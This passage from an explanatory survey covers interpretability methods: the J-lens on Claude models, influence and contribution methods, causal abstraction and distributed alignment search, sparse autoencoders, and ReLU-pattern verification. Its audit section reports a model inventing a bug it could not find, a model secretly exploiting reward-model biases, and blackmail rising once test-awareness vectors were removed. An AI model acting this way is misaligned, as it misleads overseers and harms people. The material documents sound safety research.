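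This component is small. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were active at a typical position, and together they never explained more than 10% of the states' variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. The main experiments tested whether the suffix depends more on this component than on the rest of the state.

One type of experiment swapped two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for, say, "spider" and "ant". The weights of the two vectors in the state are c = V⁺z, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the best-fitting weights. The team exchanged the two weights and left the rest of the state alone:

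z → z + V(σ(c) − c), where σ exchanges the entries of c.

Swapping the weights on two concepts would change a state with 3 on "spider" and 0.5 on "ant" to one with 0.5 on "spider" and 3 on "ant". Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the swap, it answered "6". Over 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the model gave the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

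The vector for "ant" might contain some of the vector for "6", in which case the swap would not be evidence of intermediate steps. The team therefore also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the intermediate concept.

Another experiment tested whether one vector could serve many purposes. The team replaced the vector for "France" with another country's in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. At normal strength, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while number-word swaps always failed. At double strength, the total rose to 101. Each swap covered a band of layers, so the experiment tested several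 cuts at once.

The best evidence that the J-space matters more than the rest of the state comes from directions derived without the J-lens. For 90 questions, the team derived a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging states from prompts that implied it and subtracting the average over all concepts. They split each direction into a J-space component, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space weights at their original values in all later processing, the answer changed in only 6% of trials. Most of the remainder's influence had evidently passed through the J-space in later layers.

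Some tasks bypass the J-space. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The suffix was clearly using information about the language in both tasks, but only naming the author depended on the J-lens vector.

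To see how far this division extends, the researchers suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a band of layers. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens to avoid blocking the answer itself. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice tests, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text, but on translation, summarising and writing sonnets it fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

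### Audits with the J-lens

The paper also uses the lens to look for reasoning that models leave out of their replies. In one audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had dissolved its interpretability team, and it ignored them in its reply. The lens's top words at one position in those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken them for an attempt to manipulate it. In another audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed course.

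The team also examined a model that, like the one in the audit with natural language autoencoders, secretly exploits supposed biases of reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even when the question was a simple multiplication. Neither word appeared in a control model, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

These cases show only what the lens displays. Showing that the suffix acts on it takes an intervention, such as the one in the blackmail simulation. Before the intervention, Sonnet 4.5 attempted no blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them its reasoning described the situation as a test. The team then removed the J-lens vectors for about thirty words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or 7%. It still refused in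 the great majority of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong.

If a model's silent reasoning uses words it might say, then changing what it would say if asked should also change what it does when nobody asks. To test this, the team interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on principled answers. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score in reports about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score unchanged.

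### The public review and attempts at replication

Anthropic invited an outside researcher to review its global workspace paper publicly. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts the main claims, that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful but approximate access to it. The reviewer expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but poor at confirming them, with many false positives. The reviewer also expects errors to do more harm when the lens is used to intervene on a model than when it is used to read one, because removing an imprecise vector leaves part of the concept in place and disturbs other things.

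The reviewer thinks the blackmail result may be partly an effect of suppressing a word, and only partly an effect of a silent judgement. Removing the vector for "fictional" makes the model less likely to write "fictional", and what a model writes early in its reasoning affects what it does later. The objection seems right, and it applies to any intervention on J-lens vectors that lets the model write at length before the researchers score its behaviour. It is much weaker against the spider experiment, where the output is a single token and the researchers did not change the vectors for "8" or "6".

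The reviewer and two junior colleagues also tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. Tests with several languages and with misspelt words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the set-up or because the model was weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediates had some effect, but swapping the answers always worked better. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris lie close together in this model. If so, swapping the intermediates may have worked even though the model took no intermediate step. For now, the evidence that later layers compute the answer from the intermediate comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

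Other tests on open models suggest that the J-lens has a modest advantage over the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used 25 prompts to search Minerva-7B for words that the model suppresses in its answers. The J-lens found more of these words than the logit lens at every depth, for example 23 against 20 in the lower middle layers. Erasing a direction damaged the response in 3 of the 25 cases, and the paper concludes that the J-lens is more useful for reading than for intervening.

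In one independent test, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on both GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The test first measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top choice for the next token, over 60 prompts. The J-lens ranked it lower at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, and its lead at the remaining layer was negligible. In the small model's early layers, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was never worse than 43. The test also measured the log-probability each lens gave to tokens one to five places further on, which should suit a lens averaged over future positions. The J-lens again did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small. With a gap of 8 nats, the J-lens gave the actual token a probability about 3,000 times lower than the logit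 lens did. Averaging over 150 texts instead of 30 changed little.

The first metric is a poor test of Anthropic's claim, because Gurnee and colleagues themselves report that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist discovered it, so there is little room for improvement. The test didn't look for unspoken intermediate concepts, and models this small may compute few of them. Gurnee's team says it doesn't know whether small models have a J-space like that of large ones.

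The result on the second metric is harder to dismiss. A gap of this size at every distance is surprising in a method built to capture what a model may say later, even though log-probability penalizes confident mistakes severely and a lens that lists possible topics will make many of them. The result shows that correcting an early state with an average Jacobian can make the reading worse, though it isn't evidence against the experiments on Claude. Anyone using the lens on a new model should therefore first test it on concepts they know are present.

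The J-lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has one vector per token, and "blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so in the audit it appeared only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant with a vector for each of 12,700 common words, derived from passages in which the word would come next. It found longer words about as well as short ones, but it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Even with a complete vocabulary, the lens would produce only a list of words. It could list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

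### What an average slope can miss

In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens produces mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical reason to suspect the lens. Let f(z) be the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions. If the states followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best straight-line fit to f:

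E[∂f/∂z] = Cov(f(z), z) · Cov(z)⁻¹.

Real states are not Gaussian, so the average Jacobian differs from this slope. Even the best linear fit leaves out the curvature of f. In Qwen3-8B, both errors grew with the distance between the cut and the output, so a poor reading in an early layer is weak evidence that the layer contains nothing readable.

The formula also bears on why derivatives might work better than a fitted map. The reviewer argues that fitting picks up whatever tends to accompany a state, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute, whereas a derivative reflects only the response to a tiny change. Under Yan and colleagues' conditions, however, averaging derivatives and fitting a line to the same target give the same matrix. The tuned lens must therefore differ from the J-lens because real networks break those conditions, because the tuned lens targets only the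 next token, or for both reasons.

A derivative describes small changes, and some effects appear only with large ones. At the toy state (1, 3), both ReLU functions are off, so the Jacobian is zero and no small change has any effect. But raising a from 1 to 2 makes class 1 win. If a suffix has many such thresholds, its output can stay the same until a concept is strong enough and then change sharply. An average slope shows neither the threshold nor the size of the jump.

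Averaging over contexts can also cancel an effect. A direction might raise the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all prompts and lower it by 1 in the other half, depending on how the question is phrased. The suffix would use this direction every time, but the average effect would be zero and the lens would show nothing. *REVEAL* (2026) also notes that the J-lens averages changes in the final vector before applying the normalisation, which differs from averaging the changes in the word scores because the normalisation's effect varies with context.

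Averaging over positions adds noise as well. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect of a change in the state. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words at an average of 22.1 places, up from 18.7 with all pairs. With only the strongest 1%, the average fell to 16.5, so the weaker pairs also contain some signal.

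Better averaging would still miss uses of the state that have little to do with naming a concept. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at the right width, which requires a running count of characters. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers appeared and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The suffix had used the count to break lines, but in a form that the J-lens does not detect.

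## The view that both parts must be explained through a shared variable

An explanation of even the toy network has to cover both how the inputs set a and b and how a and b then set the class. Someone who knows only the suffix's rule, a > 0.4b, can't tell which inputs belong to class 1. Knowing only how the inputs produce a and b doesn't show what the network does with them.

In a large network, the two separate accounts may also concern different things. Suppose one team trains a probe that detects an angry user, and another finds a steering vector that makes replies more apologetic. Both results could be right even if the probe reads one direction in the state and the steering vector acts on another, so together they wouldn't show that the model apologises because the user is angry. Some researchers therefore hold that explaining a behaviour requires finding a single variable at the cut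 and showing both that the input sets it and that it sets the output.

### Slices and internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, turned this idea into a method for image classifiers. They define a "slice" as a pair of functions that together make up the network, which is the same division as F = S∘P. The analyst chooses a number to explain, such as the score for "sports car", and a set of images. If S(z) stands for that one number, the influence of unit j is

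influence of j = E[∂S/∂zⱼ at z = P(x)],

averaged over the chosen images x. With a single image this is an ordinary gradient. With all the images of a class, it shows which units generally matter for that class. The Jacobian lens averages derivatives in much the same way, but for every word in the vocabulary at once. Its weights for class 1 in the toy network, 0.5 for a and −0.15 for b, are therefore also the influences of a and b on y₁, averaged over the same two states.

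The researchers then use the prefix to calculate how strongly each of the most influential units responds to each pixel, and they scale the pixels of the original image accordingly. The result shows which region of the image each unit depends on.

They tried this on VGG16, a network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, at a convolutional layer called conv4_1. For one photograph of a sports car, the two units with the most influence on the "sports car" score responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which most cars have. They then explained the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". The most influential unit for this difference responded to the region of the hard top in most of the sports car images they show. They used the suffix's derivatives to find the unit and the prefix's derivatives to find what it responds to.

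To check that they could find the right units by influence, the team built detectors for single classes. They took a later layer with 4,096 units, kept those with the strongest positive and negative influence on a class, and set the rest to zero. For comparison, they chose units by their average activity. The table gives recall, the share of a class's images that each version recognised.

| Class | Whole network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
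|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of the versions produced a false positive. The best influence-based detectors used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% were enough to match the whole network. Activation-based detectors needed at least half. A unit can evidently be very active on pictures of chainsaws but do little to make the network output "chainsaw".

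However, the detectors explain VGG16 only partly. The intact network misses 86% of chainsaws, and a detector that finds most of them lacks the units responsible for the misses. It shows which units favour "chainsaw" but not why the network usually answers something else. The researchers also tried many combinations of positive and negative units and kept the one with the best recall. Finally, the detectors set most of the layer's units to zero, a state that the prefix probably never produces.

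### From influence to contribution

A derivative shows how the output would respond if a unit changed, which differs from how much the unit is adding at its current value. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measure the latter. Their method, CODEC, borrows two terms from neuroscience: a unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Its contribution combines the two. The simplest version multiplies the unit's value by its derivative:

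contribution of j = zⱼ · ∂S/∂zⱼ.

At the toy state (2, 20), the derivatives of the score y₁ are 0.5 and −0.1, so a contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 and b contributes 20 × (−0.1) = −2. These add up to −1, the value of y₁. Although b has by far the larger activation, it lowers the score for class 1, which the activations alone would not show. Derivatives are less stable in a real network, so the team mostly uses Integrated Gradients, which averages them along a path and also gives contributions that add up to the score.

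CODEC is then used to find units that act together. In a network that classifies images, a channel is a set of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image. The team ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the classifier ResNet-50 and computed what each channel contributed to the score of the top class. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of on the activations. They call each entry in its dictionary a mode, which is a group of channels that tend to contribute to the score on the same images.

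The modes give considerable control over the network. When the team removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class "black widow", accuracy fell sharply on black widows but barely on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across the classes they tested, modes built from activations needed more channels to achieve the same effects.

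The contribution modes also matched the classes better, especially in the middle layers, although the autoencoder never received any labels. Some of this advantage arises because each contribution includes the derivative of the winning class's score. That derivative differs from class to class, so the contributions included some information about the network's answer that the activations lacked, which makes the removal experiments better evidence.

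To find out what a mode responds to, Melander and colleagues multiply the derivatives of the two parts, (∂S/∂zⱼ) · (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ), and weight the result by the pixel xᵢ. Two modes associated with "violin" responded to features such as shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other classes. The published modes cover only positive contributions, so they leave out units that count against a class. Removal also worked less well on a vision transformer than on ResNet-50, and the team has not yet used CODEC to interpret a language model.

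### Testing an algorithm by swapping one of its variables

Influence and contributions connect parts of an image to a score without stating a rule. Knowing that shiny wood and hands both raise the score for "violin" doesn't tell us whether the network needs both or whether either is enough. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in one sense researchers already know every cause inside a neural network, since they can look up all its weights and activations. But they lack a simple algorithm that describes those details faithfully and isn't a "just-so" story. In causal abstraction, the analyst therefore starts by proposing an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then matches each variable to a part of the state and tests the match with interchange interventions.

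A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S₁, keeps the third number separate, and then adds it to S₁. The analyst suspects that one hidden unit, L₃, holds S₁.

For the input [1, 3, 5], the algorithm computes S₁ = 4 and the output 9. For [4, 5, 6], it computes S₁ = 9 and the output 15. Now run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5] again, but replace S₁ = 4 with the 9 from the other input. The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. Then do the same in the network: run it on [1, 3, 5], replace the value of L₃ with the value it had for [4, 5, 6], and let the remaining layers finish. If L₃ really plays the role of S₁, the network must also output 14, although neither input gives 14 by itself. Other hypotheses about L₃ predict other outputs:

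| What L₃ holds | Sum after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the suffix uses | 1 + 3 + 5 | 9 |
| Only the third number | 1 + 3 + 6 | 10 |
| Only the first number | 4 + 3 + 5 | 12 |
| The sum of the first two | 9 + 5 | 14 |
| All three numbers, or their total | 4 + 5 + 6 | 15 |

The swap tests both parts of the network at once. The prefix must have put the right value into L₃ when it processed 4 and 5, and the suffix must combine that value with a 5 from a different input. A single result of 14 could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. It can be low even when the network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs, if the network computes its answers differently from the algorithm.

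The inserted value is also one that the network has computed. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), cites this as a reason to prefer such swaps to adding noise or setting units to a constant, as was done with the class detectors for VGG16. But swapping in values from another input can still create a combination that no input produces.

### Why swapping the whole state proves nothing

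If the analyst swaps the entire state at a complete cut, the adding network outputs 15, whatever algorithm it uses. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) includes the short proof. Call the input being run the base, and the input whose state is swapped in the donor. After the swap, the suffix receives only P(donor), so the output is S(P(donor)) = F(donor). SmolLM2 had to answer "Canberra" for the same reason. An "algorithm" with a single variable, "everything about the input", would pass this test on any network that gives the right answers.

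The swap becomes informative when part of the base state stays in place, because the suffix must then combine information from two inputs. Write z_b and z_d for the base and donor states, and let Π be the operation that keeps only the chosen part of a vector. The suffix receives

z′ = z_b + Π(z_d − z_b),

and the algorithm has to predict S(z′). Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two versions of a film review that differ only in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the state at either word alone, in an early layer, moved the model's verdict about half as far as swapping the whole layer. At that depth, then, neither word's position held all the information about the reviewer's opinion.

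A partial swap must also leave other things unchanged. In the adding network, an output of 15 would mean that L₃ had carried over the third number as well as the sum. *RAVEL*, a 2024 benchmark, scores both requirements. For instance, if researchers claim that part of the state holds a city's language, swapping that part should change the model's answer about the language but not its answers about other attributes. *RAVEL* averages the two scores and notes that a model may store two attributes in a way that no part meets both requirements.

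### Searching for the right part

The unit L₃ was convenient because it held S₁ and nothing else. More often a variable is spread over many units, and each unit holds a bit of several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can mislead. Their example is a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its state is the input rotated by 20 degrees:

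h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1.

Suppose an analyst believes that h₁ holds p. The base input is (0, 1), with state (−0.34, 0.94), and the donor is (1, 1), with state (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ held p, replacing it with the donor's value should make both p and q true. But the new state is (0.60, 0.94), and its sum of 1.54 is too small, so the network outputs "false". The network does have a separate variable for p, although this result could suggest otherwise. If the analyst first rotates both states back by 20 degrees, the coordinates are p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true".

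Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation by training. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes each step as rotating both states, swapping the chosen coordinates and rotating back. If the rows of R are the k directions to be swapped, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, the state becomes

z′ = z_b + RᵀR(z_d − z_b).

Training adjusts R so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

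Geiger, Wu and their co-workers tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first pair and the second pair are either both equal or both unequal. It should accept (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) and reject (A, B, C, C). The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two answers. In the first hidden layer, DAS found directions for both variables with an accuracy of up to 100% on swaps, whereas a search through groups of individual neurons reached only 60%. In the third layer, DAS scored no better than chance, about 50%, presumably because the network had already combined the two answers. A rival algorithm, which only stores the first object and computes everything else later, also scored about 50% in every layer. Both algorithms give the correct answer for every input, so testing only the network's answers could not have distinguished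 them.

Perfect agreement can still support the wrong description. In a second experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part of the state that behaved like the variable "the first word entails the second" with 100% accuracy. But Geiger and colleagues could split this part into two smaller ones that held the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of 97% to 98%. The prefix had apparently stored the two words separately, and later layers computed the relation between them. The adding network has the same ambiguity, since the output is 14 whether the swapped part holds the sum 9 or the separate numbers 4 and 5. The team could not split the small network's equality variables in this way, which is good evidence that those variables did represent equality.

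*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied these methods to a larger model, Llama, and concluded that it reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition.

### When a part does more than the whole

When the match is trained, the search may find directions that produce the desired output but are not the ones the network uses. To check for this, Geiger, Wu and their co-workers ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS failed on small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input. Theorists have since proved that a sufficiently flexible matching can always succeed.

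Even with the simple rotations of DAS, swapping the part it finds often changes the output more than swapping the whole state. The toy network shows how this can happen when the base is (1, −1), with state (2, 0) and y₁ = 1, and the donor is (3, −1), with state (4, 2) and y₁ = 1.6. Swapping only a raises y₁ by 1 and swapping only b lowers it by 0.4, so swapping the whole state raises it by only 0.6.

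Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a bigger change. In fourteen language models of up to 32 billion parameters, the direction it found in the last state before the output typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the search from the same starting points with an objective that aimed for the whole state's effect, the result was typically within 3% of that effect.

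This weakens a common argument for learned directions. DAS scores well above a whole-state swap on some benchmarks, but much of that lead comes from the training objective, so the higher score is weak evidence that DAS has isolated the concept more cleanly. The chainsaw detector that outperformed its own network is a similar case. The whole-state swap can't show which algorithm a network uses, but it is a useful baseline because it involves no training and measures how much effect there is to explain.

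### How many variables the account should need

A successful swap identifies one variable and leaves the rest of the state unexplained. In the discussion of *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), the researcher John Wentworth asked for more. Wentworth wanted a fairly small set of variables that determines some other part of the system almost completely, so that researchers can ignore everything else. Applied to a cut, this means a summary v = M(z), with far fewer entries than z, and a function G such that

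S(z) ≈ G(M(z)) for every reachable state z.

Wentworth thought 99% precision was a sensible everyday standard for a summary. A summary that precise would be useful even before anyone understood how the network computes it, because it would rule out many other influences on the output.

Besides being small, the summary must be easy to compute from the state and leave part of the computation to the suffix. In the toy network, the single number y₁ − y₂ determines the class but explains nothing, because computing it takes the entire suffix.

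Another commenter, Rohin Shah, replied that researchers already use sparse autoencoders to look for this kind of simplicity. Lucius Bushnaq disagreed. An autoencoder describes each state with only a few active entries, but different states use different entries, so the full description needs more variables than the state had. If the state has 1,000 numbers and the dictionary is 16 times as large, the analyst has 16,000 variables to follow. CODEC has the same property, since its standard dictionary has three times as many entries as there are channels.

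Bushnaq illustrated the problem with an imaginary model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw the animal those numbers specify. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find entries for "giraffe" and "elephant", and perhaps "fat giraffe" if its dictionary were larger. Those entries would describe the data accurately, but the drawing layers do not use the concept of a giraffe. Someone who understood the fifty numbers could set them to produce a unicorn, even if the model had never encountered one. On this view, the fifty numbers are the shared variables, and "giraffe" is only a pattern in their values.

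The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens, thought the example was unlike a language model. A language model can perform a huge number of tasks but does only one or a few at a time. A complete set of variables for all of them would be far larger than the state, and it would mostly describe nonsense, such as the height of an animal in a drawing combined with the mood of a Latin verb. It therefore makes sense for the network to reuse numbers for different tasks, and for a dictionary to separate those uses, even if each task has its own compact set of variables.

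Sam Marks and two collaborators tested a related worry, that autoencoders merely rediscover patterns in the text. They trained autoencoders on the small language model Pythia-70m and on a copy with random weights. Marks reported that most dictionary entries for the random copy activated on many tokens with no obvious pattern, and the best ones responded to a single token such as "man". Entries for the trained model looked much better. The autoencoders had evidently captured something the network had learned, but this doesn't establish that later layers compute with the same concepts.

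The *MIB* benchmark later compared methods on that question, using tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was best at locating the variables of a proposed algorithm, and that the entries of sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. This fits Bushnaq's criticism, although DAS had the advantage of being trained on the variables it had to find. The tasks were also narrow, whereas nostalgebraist's defence of sparse autoencoders is based on the many different tasks a language model has to handle.

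## Proving a property in two steps through a hidden layer

The methods described so far support their explanations with examples. Under interchange interventions, a network may match an algorithm on a thousand pairs of inputs and fail to match it on the next. Researchers in formal verification, the field of proving properties of software and hardware, instead want a partial explanation to be a guarantee, a statement about one part of the network that holds for every case it covers.

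A cut can make such guarantees easier to prove. Suppose an analyst wants to show that every input meeting a condition A leads to an output meeting a condition B. The analyst looks for a condition σ on the state and proves

A(x) ⇒ σ(P(x)) for every input x, and

σ(z) ⇒ B(S(z)) for every state z,

where ⇒ means "implies". Since F(x) = S(P(x)), it follows that A(x) ⇒ B(F(x)). The prefix proof does not involve the suffix, and the suffix proof does not involve the prefix. The suffix proof also works for any other set of inputs that leads to σ.

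Suppose we want to prove that the toy network puts every input with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 0 in class 1. We cut the network after the first hidden layer and let σ be "a is positive and at least as large as b". The prefix satisfies σ because x₂ is never positive, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 and at least as large as x₁ + x₂. Whenever σ holds, a is also larger than 0.4b, so the suffix outputs class 1. σ also explains the result, because it describes what these inputs have in common at the cut and why that is enough.

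Logicians call such a σ an interpolant. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) define an interpolant as a formula that follows from one statement, contradicts another, and uses only the variables that the two share. Here the statements are "x meets A and the prefix turns it into z" and "the suffix turns z into an output that violates B", and they share only z. If the claim about the network is true, some σ always exists, such as "z is a state that the prefix produces from an input meeting A". But using that σ to prove anything about the suffix would require reasoning about the prefix too, so the difficulty is finding a σ that is simple enough to check on both sides.

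### On/off patterns

Gopinath and colleagues, who devised the toy network, look for σ among the on/off patterns of ReLU units. A unit is on if its output is positive and off if it is zero. A pattern fixes the status of some units and leaves the others free. They call a pattern at one layer a layer property if it guarantees a property of the output.

In the toy network's second hidden layer, "c on, d off" is a layer property for class 1, because the network predicts class 1 whenever c is larger than d.

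Each on/off condition is a linear condition on the numbers at that layer, so the states that satisfy a pattern form a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The inputs that lead to those states need not form a convex region. For example, the inputs (2, 1) and (−1, 0) both satisfy the pattern "c off, d off", which produces a tie. The point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), gives a = 0, b = 1 and d = 0.1, so d is on and the network puts the point in class 2.

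A layer pattern can group inputs that reach the same pattern by different routes through the earlier layers. To separate the routes, the analyst extends the pattern backwards by fixing the earlier units as well. For "c on, d off" there are four combinations of a and b to consider, and two of them are possible:

| a | b | Inputs that also give "c on, d off" |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ > x₂ |
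| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 3x₁ > 7x₂ |

For any one combination of on/off states of the earlier units, every unit is a fixed linear function of the input, so the inputs that satisfy the layer property form a convex region. Gopinath and colleagues call the conditions that define these regions input properties. A layer property is therefore a union of convex input regions, though the number of combinations to consider doubles with each earlier unit.

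Two further terms describe how useful a pattern is. A pattern is minimal if dropping any one of its conditions would invalidate the guarantee. A pattern's support is the number of inputs that satisfy it, usually counted in a dataset. A pattern that copies the status of every unit for one image may be easy to prove but cover only that image.

Whether a pattern is minimal can depend on the prefix. In the toy network, c and d are never both positive, so "c on" alone guarantees class 1 for every input. An analyst who looked only at the last step would also need "d off", because the state (c, d) = (1, 2) would give class 2. Gopinath and colleagues define their layer properties over inputs, so "c on" is sufficient under their definition, but a suffix proof that covers every conceivable state also needs "d off".

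### Finding and proving the patterns

One of the two search methods starts from a single input and removes conditions from its on/off pattern. It relies on a solver, a program that tries either to prove a claim about the network or to find a counterexample. For the input (1, −1), the full pattern is "a on, b off, c on, d off". The method first drops the conditions on the last hidden layer, c and d, and the guarantee still holds. Dropping those on a and b as well would leave no conditions, so the method restores them and tries dropping each one separately. Both are needed, because dropping "a on" would admit the input (−1, 0), dropping "b off" would admit (2, 1), and both inputs produce a tie. The minimal pattern is therefore "a on, b off". The search needs at most one solver call per layer plus one for each unit in the widest layer.

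The other method learns patterns from data. It records which units in a layer are on for each of many inputs, then trains a decision tree to predict the output by asking whether particular units are on. Each path through the tree that ends in only one kind of output gives a candidate pattern, which the solver checks. If the solver finds a counterexample, the method adds conditions to the pattern and tries again.

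The team tested both methods on a small network with ten layers of ten units, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Relaxation produced 22 input properties. The broadest covered 3,904 of the 60,000 training images, but 13 covered fewer than 100, including two that covered only one. The decision trees found patterns within a single layer that covered between 3,075 and 5,333 images, including images of the same digit written in quite different ways.

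The more demanding test was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, and the team analysed one with six hidden layers of 50 units. The network's inputs include the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and its five possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and four turns. The team used a decision tree to find a pattern for "clear of conflict" at the fifth layer, which covered about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs. They proved a version of it in five minutes, after two rounds of added conditions. This version may cover fewer inputs than the original pattern.

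They then used the pattern to prove that the network advises "clear of conflict" throughout three regions of the input space:

| Region | Direct proof | Training inputs in the region that fit the pattern | Proof using the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 195 of 195 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | unfinished after 12 hours | 5,276 of 7,618 | about 1 hour for the part covered, then parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
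| 3 | about 5 hours | 256 of 441 | 6 minutes for the part covered, then parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only the proof for region 1 follows the two-step scheme. The prefix took two minutes and the suffix five, but the suffix proof succeeded only after the pattern fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units, so the pattern is not a short explanation. In the other regions, the pattern left many inputs uncovered. The team therefore used the patterns of earlier layers to divide each region into smaller cases, and checked each case from input to output. The cut helped them choose the cases but did not separate the two parts of the network. The times for parallel jobs understate the total computing.

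Some of the results were easier to interpret. The team started from one input that satisfied a pattern at the second layer, then removed conditions on the input for as long as the remaining ones still guaranteed the pattern. They found that at that distance and those angles, the network advises "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid property they had not known about.

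### Prophecy

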